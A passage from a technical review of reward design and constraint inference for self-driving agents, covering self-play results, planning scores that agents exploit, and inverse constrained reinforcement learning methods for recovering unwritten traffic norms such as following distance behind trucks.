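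The two rewards were compared by driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With 256 samples in each training update, Roach's reward scored 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's fell to 2 and the simple one rose to 38. Their best scores were therefore fairly close, but the simple reward allows training on far more data, and with 300 million samples its score reached 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, the best imitation-trained planner scored 62, and a rule-based planner with privileged information about the test scenarios scored 73.

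This reward fails the first test in the audit, because a crash halfway through the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns none. Yet the trained car had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach and almost none with pedestrians. A crash forfeits the rest of the route, so among cars that drive, the reward favors those that avoid crashing. The audit tests whether an operator could use a reward to judge if a car is safe enough to deploy, and a reward can fail those tests and still train a good driver.

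The protection weakens toward the end of a route, because a car with 2 points left to earn loses only 3 by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues saw a version of this problem in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, where each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Their agents drove aggressively until the team added a bonus for every moment without a crash. The reward with this bonus passes the first test, because a parked car earns 60 points and a crash halfway earns about 50. It does badly on the second, because the break-even point on a 100 m drive is one collision every 76 m. The trained car scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to it, the best results for a learned planner in the main comparison.

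Even this reward includes a norm that the designers had to add by hand, a penalty for distance from the lane center. Without it, the car still reached its destination but used the whole road surface as if there were no lanes, which Jaeger and colleagues call unnatural-looking.

No term in the reward requires a following distance. The time-to-collision term projects every vehicle forward for one second at constant speed and penalizes the car if the projections overlap. If the car follows a truck at exactly the truck's speed, the projections never overlap, so it could drive 2 m behind the truck at 80 km/h without a penalty. The two-second rule requires 44 m at that speed. The car might still learn to keep a longer distance because vehicles ahead sometimes brake, but that distance would depend on how the simulated traffic brakes.

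### What emerges when cars train against one another

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained at a larger scale with GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 road users learn at once and share one neural network, an approach called self-play. Agents earn reward for reaching their goals and for staying centered in their lanes and aligned with them, and they lose reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt movements. The weights on these terms vary randomly across agents. Each agent receives its own weights but not the others', so it must learn to deal with both cautious and reckless drivers. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight processors.

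The resulting agent beat the previous best systems in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, another simulator based on recorded traffic, without training on data from any of them. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine of these to errors in the test, such as a vehicle appearing inside the car. In Waymax they judged only five of 187 collisions to be both avoidable and the agent's fault. They made these judgments themselves, but they released videos of the incidents.

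In a separate simulation, the agents drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. Humans average 829,000 km per reported crash, but the agents drove only among copies of the same policy, with their weights set to favor safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody can make claims about real roads until the policy has moved out of simulation.

The agents learned to merge even though the reward has no term for letting others in, which is the most interesting result for unwritten norms. They took turns in zipper merges, and when an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway, every car eventually got through. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, parking cars on the ramp raised the average speed, but here each car pursues its own goal and gets little reward for staying put. A car that doesn't yield also risks hitting another that doesn't either. This is good evidence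 that some cooperative behavior doesn't have to be written down if agents train with enough other drivers.

Cars trained on hand-written rewards may not cooperate in the way people expect. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on combining self-play with a human driving model, argues that agents trained only for reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. GIGAFLOW, however, scored 0.62 on a test of resemblance to recorded human driving, higher than several models trained on human data. A general score like this can't show whether a car leaves more room behind a truck than behind another car.

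### Testing the norms directly

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) checked rules one at a time. They trained cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They modeled the reward on GIGAFLOW's but included no penalty at stop lines, which they treated as yield lines. Their two neural networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had much less training. In CARLA, the better one had collision results broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, but its driving score on the main set of routes was only 29, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93.

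Sisask and colleagues first set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had apparently developed their own convention for who goes first. This works when both cars have learned it, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

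The car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Driving behind the pedestrian avoids a collision and saves time, so the reward doesn't encourage the car to do anything else. The car did much better at turning from the correct lane, failing in only one of 128 scenarios, but it changed lanes for left turns only one to three seconds before the turn.

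| Situation | What the cars did | Is there a reward term for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning from the correct lane | Succeeded in 127 of 128 scenarios | Only indirectly, through waypoints and lane position |
| Side road with a yield line | The car on the side road yielded in 41% | No |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% | No |
| Pedestrian already crossing | Stopped or passed behind in 85% | No |

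The reward penalized running red lights, but the cars learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane, passing the light and returning. The simulator drew the stop line only across the lanes entering an intersection, so this route never crossed it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the rest came from a difference between their definition of running a red light and CARLA's. They believe GIGAFLOW used a very similar penalty, yet it had very few violations.

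The engineers suggest closing the loophole with a penalty for driving through an intersection on red, and adding another for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Yielding is harder to score. Although it is a written rule and the simulator provides every car's exact position and speed, they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line.

More training or a larger network might improve these results. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that cars trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 29.9% of tests among replayed human drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 18.0%, while increasing the number of maps to 50,000, without any human data, reduced it to 4.9%. However, the study by Sisask and colleagues shows that a car can avoid collisions without following the rules people use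 to avoid them.

### What current rewards contain

Many recent systems take their reward from a planning score, a formula that researchers originally designed to evaluate planned driving. *DriveReward* (2026) gives the formula for one common example, the PDM score:

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays in the drivable area. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The other terms are progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$).

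This reward handles crashes better than the older ones did. A crash scores zero, while a parked car that gets full marks for time to collision and comfort scores 7/12, or 0.58. The reward still does poorly on the indifference test, because driving scores the same on average as parking if 7 trips in 12 succeed and the rest crash. On a 100 m drive, that is one collision every 190 m. A car that covers the whole distance but fails the time-to-collision test also scores 0.58.

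Several systems modify or extend the PDM score. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) used an extended version that also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Trained on the safety terms alone, its planner avoided collisions but made little progress, and scored 72.0. Adding progress raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) first uses the PDM score alone to encourage progress, then replaces it with rewards for safety and for ending up in the right place. *DriveReward* adds a vision-language model's estimates of how well the car follows commands and obeys the law.

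| Reward | Progress | Safety and written rules | Style of driving | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Route completion | Collisions, road edge, red lights, stop signs, speed limit | Lane position, comfort | Only if a collision is about a second away |
| GIGAFLOW | Reaching goals | Collisions, red lights, stop signs | Lane position and direction, smoothness | None |
| Sisask and colleagues | Reaching waypoints, moving | Collisions, road edge, red lights | Lane position and direction, smoothness | None |
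| PDM score | Progress | At-fault collisions, drivable area | Comfort | Through time to collision |
| Extended PDM score | Progress | The same, plus driving direction and traffic lights | Comfort, lane keeping | Through time to collision |

*RAPiD* (2026) comes closest to the truck norm. It scores trajectories with a version of the PDM score that penalizes speeding and driving unsafely close to the vehicle ahead, but its description mentions no adjustment for vehicle type. None of the rewards in the table has a term for traffic density or vehicle type, so they omit both of Baert and colleagues' examples. The benchmarks have the same gap because they measure collisions, progress, comfort and some written rules. A car could therefore get an excellent score while driving too close to every truck, provided it never hit one.

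### Training for the score

When a score becomes the reward, an improvement in the score is weak evidence of better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of the validity of these metrics, reproduced the results of the planner Qwen-Drive, whose PDM score rose from 87.9 to 90.5 after reinforcement learning. The training reward used the same progress, time-to-collision and comfort terms with slightly different weights, plus a term for staying close to the recorded human path. The gain could reflect better driving, a better fit to the formula, or both.

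The nuPlan score weights progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with a reward that added up these terms in the same ratio, and doubled the number of samples, their score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, slightly above the best rule-based planner. But in preliminary experiments, the same kind of reward made driving in CARLA worse. A parked car loses only the progress term, so it still gets 11/16 of the maximum reward. Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so they can hardly avoid driving, whereas an agent in CARLA can collect this reward by staying still. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the reward only to people who want the highest possible nuPlan score.

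A score also determines which rules an agent has reason to learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan ignores red-light violations and rewards progress, so an agent can raise its score by running a red light. Jaeger and colleagues dropped their penalties for running red lights and stop signs when they trained for nuPlan, partly because the score doesn't count these violations and partly because the recorded human drivers often appear to commit them, sometimes because of labeling errors. The score does penalize speeding, and the human drivers score lower than almost every planner because they often go slightly over the limit. An agent trained for the score therefore learns to drive less like them.

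Scores based on human judgments can have loopholes too. One of Waymo's scores compares a planned path with up to three paths that people have rated, so it could in principle capture norms that nobody has written down. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways to exploit it. The score checks the car's position only after 3 and 5 seconds, so a planner can drift off the path between those checks without losing points. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a planner can learn to copy whichever is easiest. The paper's training reward therefore checks the position every second and combines all the rated paths, with fixed weights that favor the highest-rated ones.

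## Can costs be inferred from drivers who follow the norms?

If nobody can write down a cost for driving too close to trucks, an engineer could record drivers who keep their distance and have a program infer the cost from the recordings. Each recording is a demonstration, a trajectory of a person or agent who supposedly obeys the constraints. Researchers call that person or agent an expert.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older form of this idea, infers a reward function from demonstrations, but many reward functions fit the same behavior. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the extreme case, in which a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) narrows the problem by assuming that the reward is known and inferring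 only the cost function.

When the reward is known, an action that would earn more reward but that experts never take is probably forbidden. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a river with two bridges and a lion on the lower one, which is on the shorter route. An agent that knows only the reward takes the lower bridge and gets eaten, but one that has watched an expert take the longer route can conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learns about the lion.

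### Ruling out the routes that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that experts usually choose trajectories with a high reward but sometimes settle for worse ones. A permitted trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ then has probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. A new constraint removes some trajectories from $Z$, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any trajectory that an expert took.

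On the small grid with the short wall, the direct route has a reward of −4 and the detour −8. If these are the only routes and nothing is forbidden, an expert takes the direct route 98.2% of the time, and the chance that three experts in a row take the detour is about six in a million. If the gap in the wall is forbidden, all three are certain to take the detour, so the program infers that the gap is forbidden. Forbidding a cell in a far corner would barely change the probability of the detours, so the program does not mark that cell as forbidden, even if it is.

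One constraint is rarely enough, so the program adds constraints greedily. It picks the one that removes the most probability, recalculates and picks the next, stopping when another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behavior. After $i$ rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ constraints would remove. This minimum is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%. The stopping rule matters because a program that could forbid any combination of states and actions would fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything the experts didn't do.

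Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints on locations, actions and terrain features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and agents would rarely have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a permissive stopping rule, it often inferred constraints that did not exist.

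They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward by applying ordinary IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program then detected the obstacle, along with three spurious constraints. An engineer could similarly learn a reward from drivers who are following cars, then look for a constraint that explains what changes behind a truck. This would help with a basic difficulty of ICRL on real roads, where nobody knows a human driver's reward function.

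The method cannot learn a constraint that any demonstration violates. If one driver tailgates a truck, it cannot learn that drivers must keep a minimum gap behind trucks. The calculation is exact only in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's program tracks every state, which is practical for 81 cells but not for a car whose speed and position vary continuously. Malik and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs a number $f(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 indicating how likely the action is to be permitted.

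In the version that Liu and colleagues adapted for their benchmark, the cost of a whole trajectory is 1 minus the product of the $f$ values of its steps. A single step with an $f$ near 0 gives the trajectory a cost near 1. Many steps with an $f$ slightly below 1 can also produce a high cost. For example, 100 steps at 0.99 have a product of 0.37, so the cost is 0.63.

Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy learns to maximize the known reward under the current constraint. The network then raises $f$ for what the experts did and lowers it for what the policy did. Where the policy behaves like the experts, the adjustments cancel out. An extra term penalizes the network for forbidding too much, which serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule.

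### Why random environments need causal entropy

On a road, the same action can have different results because other drivers may brake, change lanes or do nothing. Baert and colleagues designed their method for such environments. Their main change concerns entropy, a measure of randomness.

Demonstrations never determine an expert's policy completely, so a program needs a rule for choosing among the policies that fit. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random one. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this choice can be justified by a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The maximum entropy distribution minimizes the expected prediction error (measured as log loss) against this adversary.

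In a random environment, a trajectory's entropy comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from the environment's responses. The part from the agent's choices is the causal entropy, and those choices should be judged only by that part.

Suppose a driver can take either of two roads with the same expected reward. The first always leads to the same traffic situation, and the second leads to one of four equally likely situations. If the driver takes the second road with probability $p$, the total entropy is

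$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+p\ln 4.$$

Total entropy is highest at $p=0.8$, because the second road offers four possible trajectories and the first only one. Causal entropy leaves out the last term and is highest at $p=0.5$. If real drivers split evenly, a program that uses total entropy predicts that 80% of them will take the second road, but only 50% do. It may then infer that drivers follow a norm against unpredictable roads, when none do. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the same problem from the learner's side, where counting the environment's randomness as a bonus can produce policies that head for the most random states.

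An earlier method by McPherson and colleagues (2021) also used causal entropy to infer constraints, but Baert and colleagues point out that its running time grows with the cube of the number of states. It also cannot handle continuous speeds and positions.

### The algorithm step by step

Baert and colleagues describe behavior by a list of features, $\phi(s,a)$. These are non-negative numbers, such as 1 when the car is close behind a truck and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for a policy that earns a high reward and stays as random as possible, while showing each feature about as often as the experts do. In the journal version, Baert and colleagues write this as

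$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(\tau)+\beta H(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big|\,\mathbb{E}_D[\phi(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(\tau)]\,\big|\le\alpha .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average over the learner's own trajectories $\tau$. $H$ is the causal entropy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. Baert and colleagues call $\alpha$ a budget here too, but it limits the mismatch between the learner and the experts instead of the cost. The inferred cost function is $C(s,a)=\lambda\cdot\phi(s,a)$, the sum of the features, each weighted by its multiplier in $\lambda$.

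The algorithm first trains a policy with no cost to show what the reward alone encourages. It then alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers.

For the policy update, the learner receives the known reward minus the current cost, plus a bonus for entropy. The best policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

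where $Q$ is the value of taking the action and acting well afterwards, and $V$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that closing up on a truck is worth 0.3 more than hanging back and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The learner then closes up 95% of the time. If closing up costs 0.6, it is worth 0.3 less than hanging back, and the learner does it only 5% of the time. Without the entropy term, the learner would switch from always to never at a cost of 0.3, so it could not imitate experts who do something occasionally.

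For the multiplier update, the program compares how often the learner and the experts show each feature:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_D[\phi])\big).$$

Suppose experts spend 5% of their time close behind trucks and the learner, trained without a cost, spends 40%. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the multiplier rises by the difference, from 0 to 0.35. The learner trains again with this cost and spends 15% of its time close behind trucks, so the multiplier rises by another 0.10, to 0.45. If the next policy spends 5%, the multiplier stays at 0.45. The designer doesn't have to choose the penalty by hand, but still has to define "close behind a truck" unless the program also learns the features.

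Baert and colleagues learn the costs by replacing the hand-written list with a neural network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They update the network along with the multipliers. Before the main training, the network learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories from both the experts and the unconstrained learner.

The published formulas don't quite match the update. In both versions, the multipliers cannot be negative, and the update penalizes only features that the learner shows more often than the experts. This agrees with the text, which says that features found in the learner's trajectories but not in the experts' receive a higher cost. But the constraint in the 2023 version, read literally, limits only how much less often the learner may show a feature than the experts do. The journal version limits the difference in both directions.

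A second error in the formulas could matter to anyone who extends the method. Baert and colleagues suggest that a larger $\alpha$ might make the method more tolerant of imperfect demonstrations, but $\alpha$ has the wrong sign for this in the printed multiplier update. A larger value would make the cost grow faster, even for a learner that already matches the experts. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which all use $\alpha = 0$.

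Since the multipliers can't be negative, they can only discourage a feature. If experts signal before every lane change and the learner signals before half of them, only a negative multiplier on signaling would help, so the multiplier stays at zero. The cost needs a different feature, such as changing lanes without signaling, which the neural network might not discover.

The same restriction affects the truck norm when the experts are ordinary drivers. The drivers in Sayer and colleagues' study followed light trucks more closely than cars. If the learner already keeps further back than the recorded drivers, the multiplier stays at zero and the learner acquires no norm about trucks. The method therefore depends on finding drivers who follow the norm, and someone has to pick them out before knowing exactly what the norm is.

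### Results on the simulated robots

The experts in Baert and colleagues' experiments are simulated agents trained with the true cost function. Each task used 10 to 50 of their trajectories. The learner was not given the true cost function, which was used only to train the experts and to count the learner's violations.

They compared their method with Malik and colleagues' method, one by Liu and colleagues that infers a range of plausible constraints rather than one, and generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL). GACL trains a classifier to tell expert behavior from the learner's and lowers the reward for behavior the classifier labels as unlike an expert's.

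On the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum tasks, the new method earned more reward and broke the constraint less often than the other methods. On the ant, it did about as well as they did. On the swimmer, it broke the constraint least often, but GACL earned more reward. In many tasks, the learner still did worse than the experts.

The results depend heavily on $\beta$, the weight on entropy. For the two hardest robots, the table gives the share of time steps in which the trained learner broke the constraint.

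| Setting | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.00001$ | 33% | 22% |
| $\beta=0.0001$ | 0.2% | 11% |
| $\beta=0.001$ | 12% | 12% |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 11% | 17% |
| Without pre-trained features | 22% | 23% |

Baert and colleagues explain that a small $\beta$ makes the method overfit the demonstrations and a large one makes the policy too random, so they recommend tuning it for each environment. This is easy on a test task, where the researcher knows the true constraint and can count violations, but nobody can count violations of an unwritten norm. An engineer could instead check how well the learner predicts held-out demonstrations, though the experiments do not show whether that would pick the right value.

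The grid experiments tested the effect of randomness directly, by having the environment ignore the agent's action more and more often. As randomness increased, Baert and colleagues' method lost a little reward and had slightly more violations, while the methods based on ordinary entropy did much worse when randomness was high. This is the best evidence for causal entropy, since the theory predicts this pattern.

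The journal version added a comparison with another method, Learning Constraints from Demonstrations (LCfD), which generates trajectories that reach the goal with at least as much reward as the experts earn on average, then infers which constraints would rule them out. LCfD always recovered the true constraints when the grid was not random, but became unreliable as randomness increased. Lowering the reward required of the generated trajectories reduced the violations but took much more computation.

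### The highway task

The highway task is the closest of these tests to real driving. Liu and colleagues divided recordings of German traffic into 3,041 scenarios. In each run, the agent takes over one car and has to reach the end of the road in time without colliding or leaving the road. It observes 76 numbers, including its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. One version of the task imposes the 40 m/s speed limit, and the other imposes the 20 m minimum distance.

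Liu and colleagues tested four methods on it and reported the share of runs in which the learner broke the constraint and the average reward it collected before doing so.

| Method | Speed: runs with a violation | Speed: reward | Distance: runs with a violation | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier with a multiplier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
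| Malik and colleagues | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars did. The remaining rewards are too noisy to rank the methods with confidence, since their standard deviations are all above 10. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, and they were least reliable in the task with the distance constraint.

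Baert and colleagues later reported that their method outperformed the others by a large margin in both versions. Their figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they measured the share of time steps with a violation instead of the share of runs. They attribute the advantage to the randomness of traffic, which is plausible given the grid results. Even the expert trained with the true constraint could not avoid every violation, because some runs begin with the car already violating the constraint. Baert and colleagues also call the two thresholds arbitrary, although Liu and colleagues chose them by experiment to make a good test.

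The paper that introduced the benchmark also mentions the norms about trucks and heavy traffic, again without a source, but the benchmark tests neither. In each version of the task, artificial drivers obey one fixed limit on a quantity that the agent observes directly, and the program has to recover that limit from their driving.

A norm that depends on context is harder to recover, even from perfect demonstrations. Suppose that experts leave three seconds behind trucks and two behind cars, and that 30% of the vehicles they follow are trucks. If the only relevant feature is a gap of less than three seconds, it is present 70% of the time for the experts and 100% of the time for a learner that always keeps two seconds, so the multiplier rises. The learner can get down to 70% by dropping back behind trucks, or behind any vehicles where this adds little delay. In the second case, it matches the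 experts' average without learning the norm. To distinguish the two cases, it needs a feature that combines the gap with the type of vehicle, which it can't learn if it doesn't observe vehicle types.

Combining constraints also makes the task harder. When Liu and colleagues imposed the speed and distance limits together, the learners violated each about as often as before but earned much less reward. Two limits are far fewer than the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for a real traffic code.

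Real drivers also break their own norms. Liu and colleagues simulated this on the half-cheetah by adding random actions to the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories contained a violation. The learners then broke the constraint much more often. Malik and colleagues' method was the most robust, but even it did far worse at 80%. This may be a more realistic test for the two-second rule than the highway task, because a quarter of drivers break that rule even in free-flowing traffic.

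### Does ICRL improve on ordinary IRL?

Baert and colleagues argue that ordinary IRL is unsuitable for learning constraints. Experts avoid some states because they are forbidden and others because they offer little reward, and IRL does not distinguish between the two. An agent that ends up somewhere unfamiliar may therefore break a rule without being penalized by its learned reward. ICRL is given the reward, so it can identify which avoided states would have been worth visiting and assign a cost to those.

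Hugessen and colleagues (2024) dispute that ICRL improves on ordinary IRL. The equations in Baert and colleagues' own paper lend the objection some support. During training, their policy responds to

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

which is an ordinary reward function. IRL based on maximum causal entropy also looks for weights on features that make the learner's averages match the experts'. If an engineer gives such a program the known reward as one of its features, fixes the weight on it and allows only negative weights on the rest, it solves the same problem as Baert and colleagues' method with zero slack. ICRL's advantage would then come from knowing part of the reward in advance, which an IRL program could use too.

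The experimental evidence against IRL is also weak, because it comes from GACL, which had the most violations on the random grid but doesn't represent IRL well. GACL also receives the known reward, so it doesn't test what happens when a program has to infer everything. Its penalty is the logarithm of the classifier's output, so a step rated 0.01 loses 4.6 points and a step rated 0.5 loses only 0.7. The penalty therefore hardly deters the agent when the classifier is uncertain. Baert and colleagues suspect that the classifier also generalizes badly to situations it has not seen. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GACL had or tied for the lowest violation rate on six of the seven robot and highway tasks, although it usually earned less reward than their method.

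The argument about unfamiliar states is also weaker than it appears, because ICRL can identify a forbidden state only if the learner visits it during training. If neither the experts nor the learner visits a state, the demonstrations provide no evidence about it, and its cost depends on how the neural network happens to generalize.

A separate cost function could still be useful when the reward changes. An IRL program trained on the grid with the short wall might learn a penalty of 5, which is too small for the long wall. An engineer who has a separate cost can set a budget and let training find the new multiplier. In their survey, Liu and colleagues likewise defend ICRL by arguing that inferred constraints carry over to other environments. A fair test would compare ICRL with an IRL method that is given the same reward, on a task where the reward changes after the constraint is learned.

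### Later methods and rules that depend on the past

Researchers have since tried to relax several of these assumptions. The survey lists methods that learn from demonstrations covering only part of the environment, infer rewards and constraints together, or use demonstrations from several agents.

Several of these could help with the truck norm. Kim and colleagues (2023) use demonstrations of different tasks, which makes it easier to separate a shared constraint from one expert's goal. If drivers who are late for work and drivers on a scenic tour all hang back behind trucks, a shared constraint explains this better than a shared lack of hurry. Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat every mixture of the experts' average features as safe. If one expert spends 5% of the time close behind trucks and another spends 9%, a policy that spends 7% there is acceptable if its other features also fall between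 theirs. Baert and colleagues object that this approach can overfit, since it treats everything outside the experts' range as suspect.

Another practical problem is that Baert and colleagues' learner has to drive during training. It starts with no constraints, so it breaks the rules at first, which is unacceptable on a public road. Training in a simulator avoids the danger, but the result then depends on how the simulated traffic responds to a car that drives badly. Methods that learn from recordings alone would avoid this problem.

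None of this helps with norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as waiting a minute behind a broken-down van, unless the state includes a timer. Temporal logic can express such norms directly. According to Scobee and Sastry, a method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018) uses demonstrations to calculate the probability that the agent was trying to satisfy a given logical specification, such as doing one thing before another. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, express norms as a logic program, which they say makes the norms easier to interpret and to transfer to similar environments. An engineer can read and correct such a rule, which is hardly possible with a neural network's weights.

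This is difficult because a program has to search a very large number of possible rules. With 20 conditions to choose from and waits of 1 to 60 seconds, the template "do A only if B has been true for the last $n$ seconds and C is true now" has 410,400 versions. Existing benchmarks don't test whether a program can find the right rule. In the journal version of their paper, Baert and colleagues call for tasks with constraints on sequences of events.

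Demonstrations may also fail to determine the numbers in a rule. If every recorded driver waited at least 70 seconds before passing a broken-down van, any required wait of up to 70 seconds fits the recordings. Scobee and Sastry's criterion would choose the strictest of these, 70 seconds. If one impatient driver had passed after 10 seconds, the inferred wait would fall to 10 seconds.

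## What does an inferred cost represent, and where does it stop holding?

When a cost function is inferred from recorded driving, many others usually fit the same recordings, and they can lead to different behavior once the car, the task or the traffic changes. For example, recordings of drivers waiting behind a broken-down van are consistent with any minimum required wait up to the shortest one observed.

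### Many costs fit the same driving

Suppose an agent on the grid with the short wall takes the 8-step detour instead of the 4-step direct route. The cell in the gap may be forbidden, or it may be allowed but muddy, so that entering it lowers the reward by 5. Either would explain the detour, so no number of recordings on that grid can show which is true. If somebody extends the wall so that the detour takes 20 steps, the agent will still take it if the cell is forbidden, but will go straight through the gap if the cell is only muddy.

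Many pairs of reward and cost can explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. Inferring a reward alone is also ambiguous. According to a theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in a fixed environment leave two things about the reward undetermined. The reward could give the agent a bonus for entering a state and deduct it later, since this doesn't affect which policy is best. It could also have any value in states the expert never visits.

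Inferred costs remain unreliable in places the expert never visited, even when the reward is known. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines the set of all costs that are consistent with an expert's behavior, and *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition. Under this definition, an action the expert avoids must carry an extra cost if it would earn more reward, and carries none otherwise. Suppose drivers on an empty highway never use the hard shoulder because they would gain nothing there. The definition then puts no cost on the shoulder, although driving there is illegal. An agent that later gets stuck in a jam could earn more reward by using the shoulder, and would incur no cost for doing so.

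Other methods tend to produce constraints that forbid everything the experts didn't do, not just what is unsafe, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out. An unvisited state may be dangerous, unrewarding or missing from the recordings, but such a constraint forbids it in all three cases.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that there are too many combinations of constraints to search exactly for the smallest one that fits. It instead searches directly for a policy that makes the demonstrations likely, without identifying the constraints. This is reasonable if an engineer only wants the same driving in the same place.

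*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that infers constraints from safe demonstrations. The method learns from recordings how the vehicle responds to its controls, then simulates small changes to the demonstrated behavior and treats those that would have earned more reward as violations of the constraint. On simulated robots, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from recordings alone. But it assumes that the experts could not have earned more reward through small changes without breaking a rule, so a driver who hangs back out of inattention would appear to be following a norm.

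### The inferred set includes every point of no return

Even with perfect demonstrations and a known reward, inference may recover something other than the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of driving through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the driver can no longer avoid hitting one, such as being 2 m from a tree at high speed.

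A policy that never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because a car inside the tube is bound to hit one. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the tube never hits a tree, because the tube includes the failure set. The two rules therefore allow exactly the same policies, and we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which rule the driver was following.

The second step shows which of the two sets the program returns. It trains a classifier to distinguish states visited by an unconstrained learner from states visited by the expert. Let $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ be how often each of them visits state $s$. The ideal classifier is

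$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

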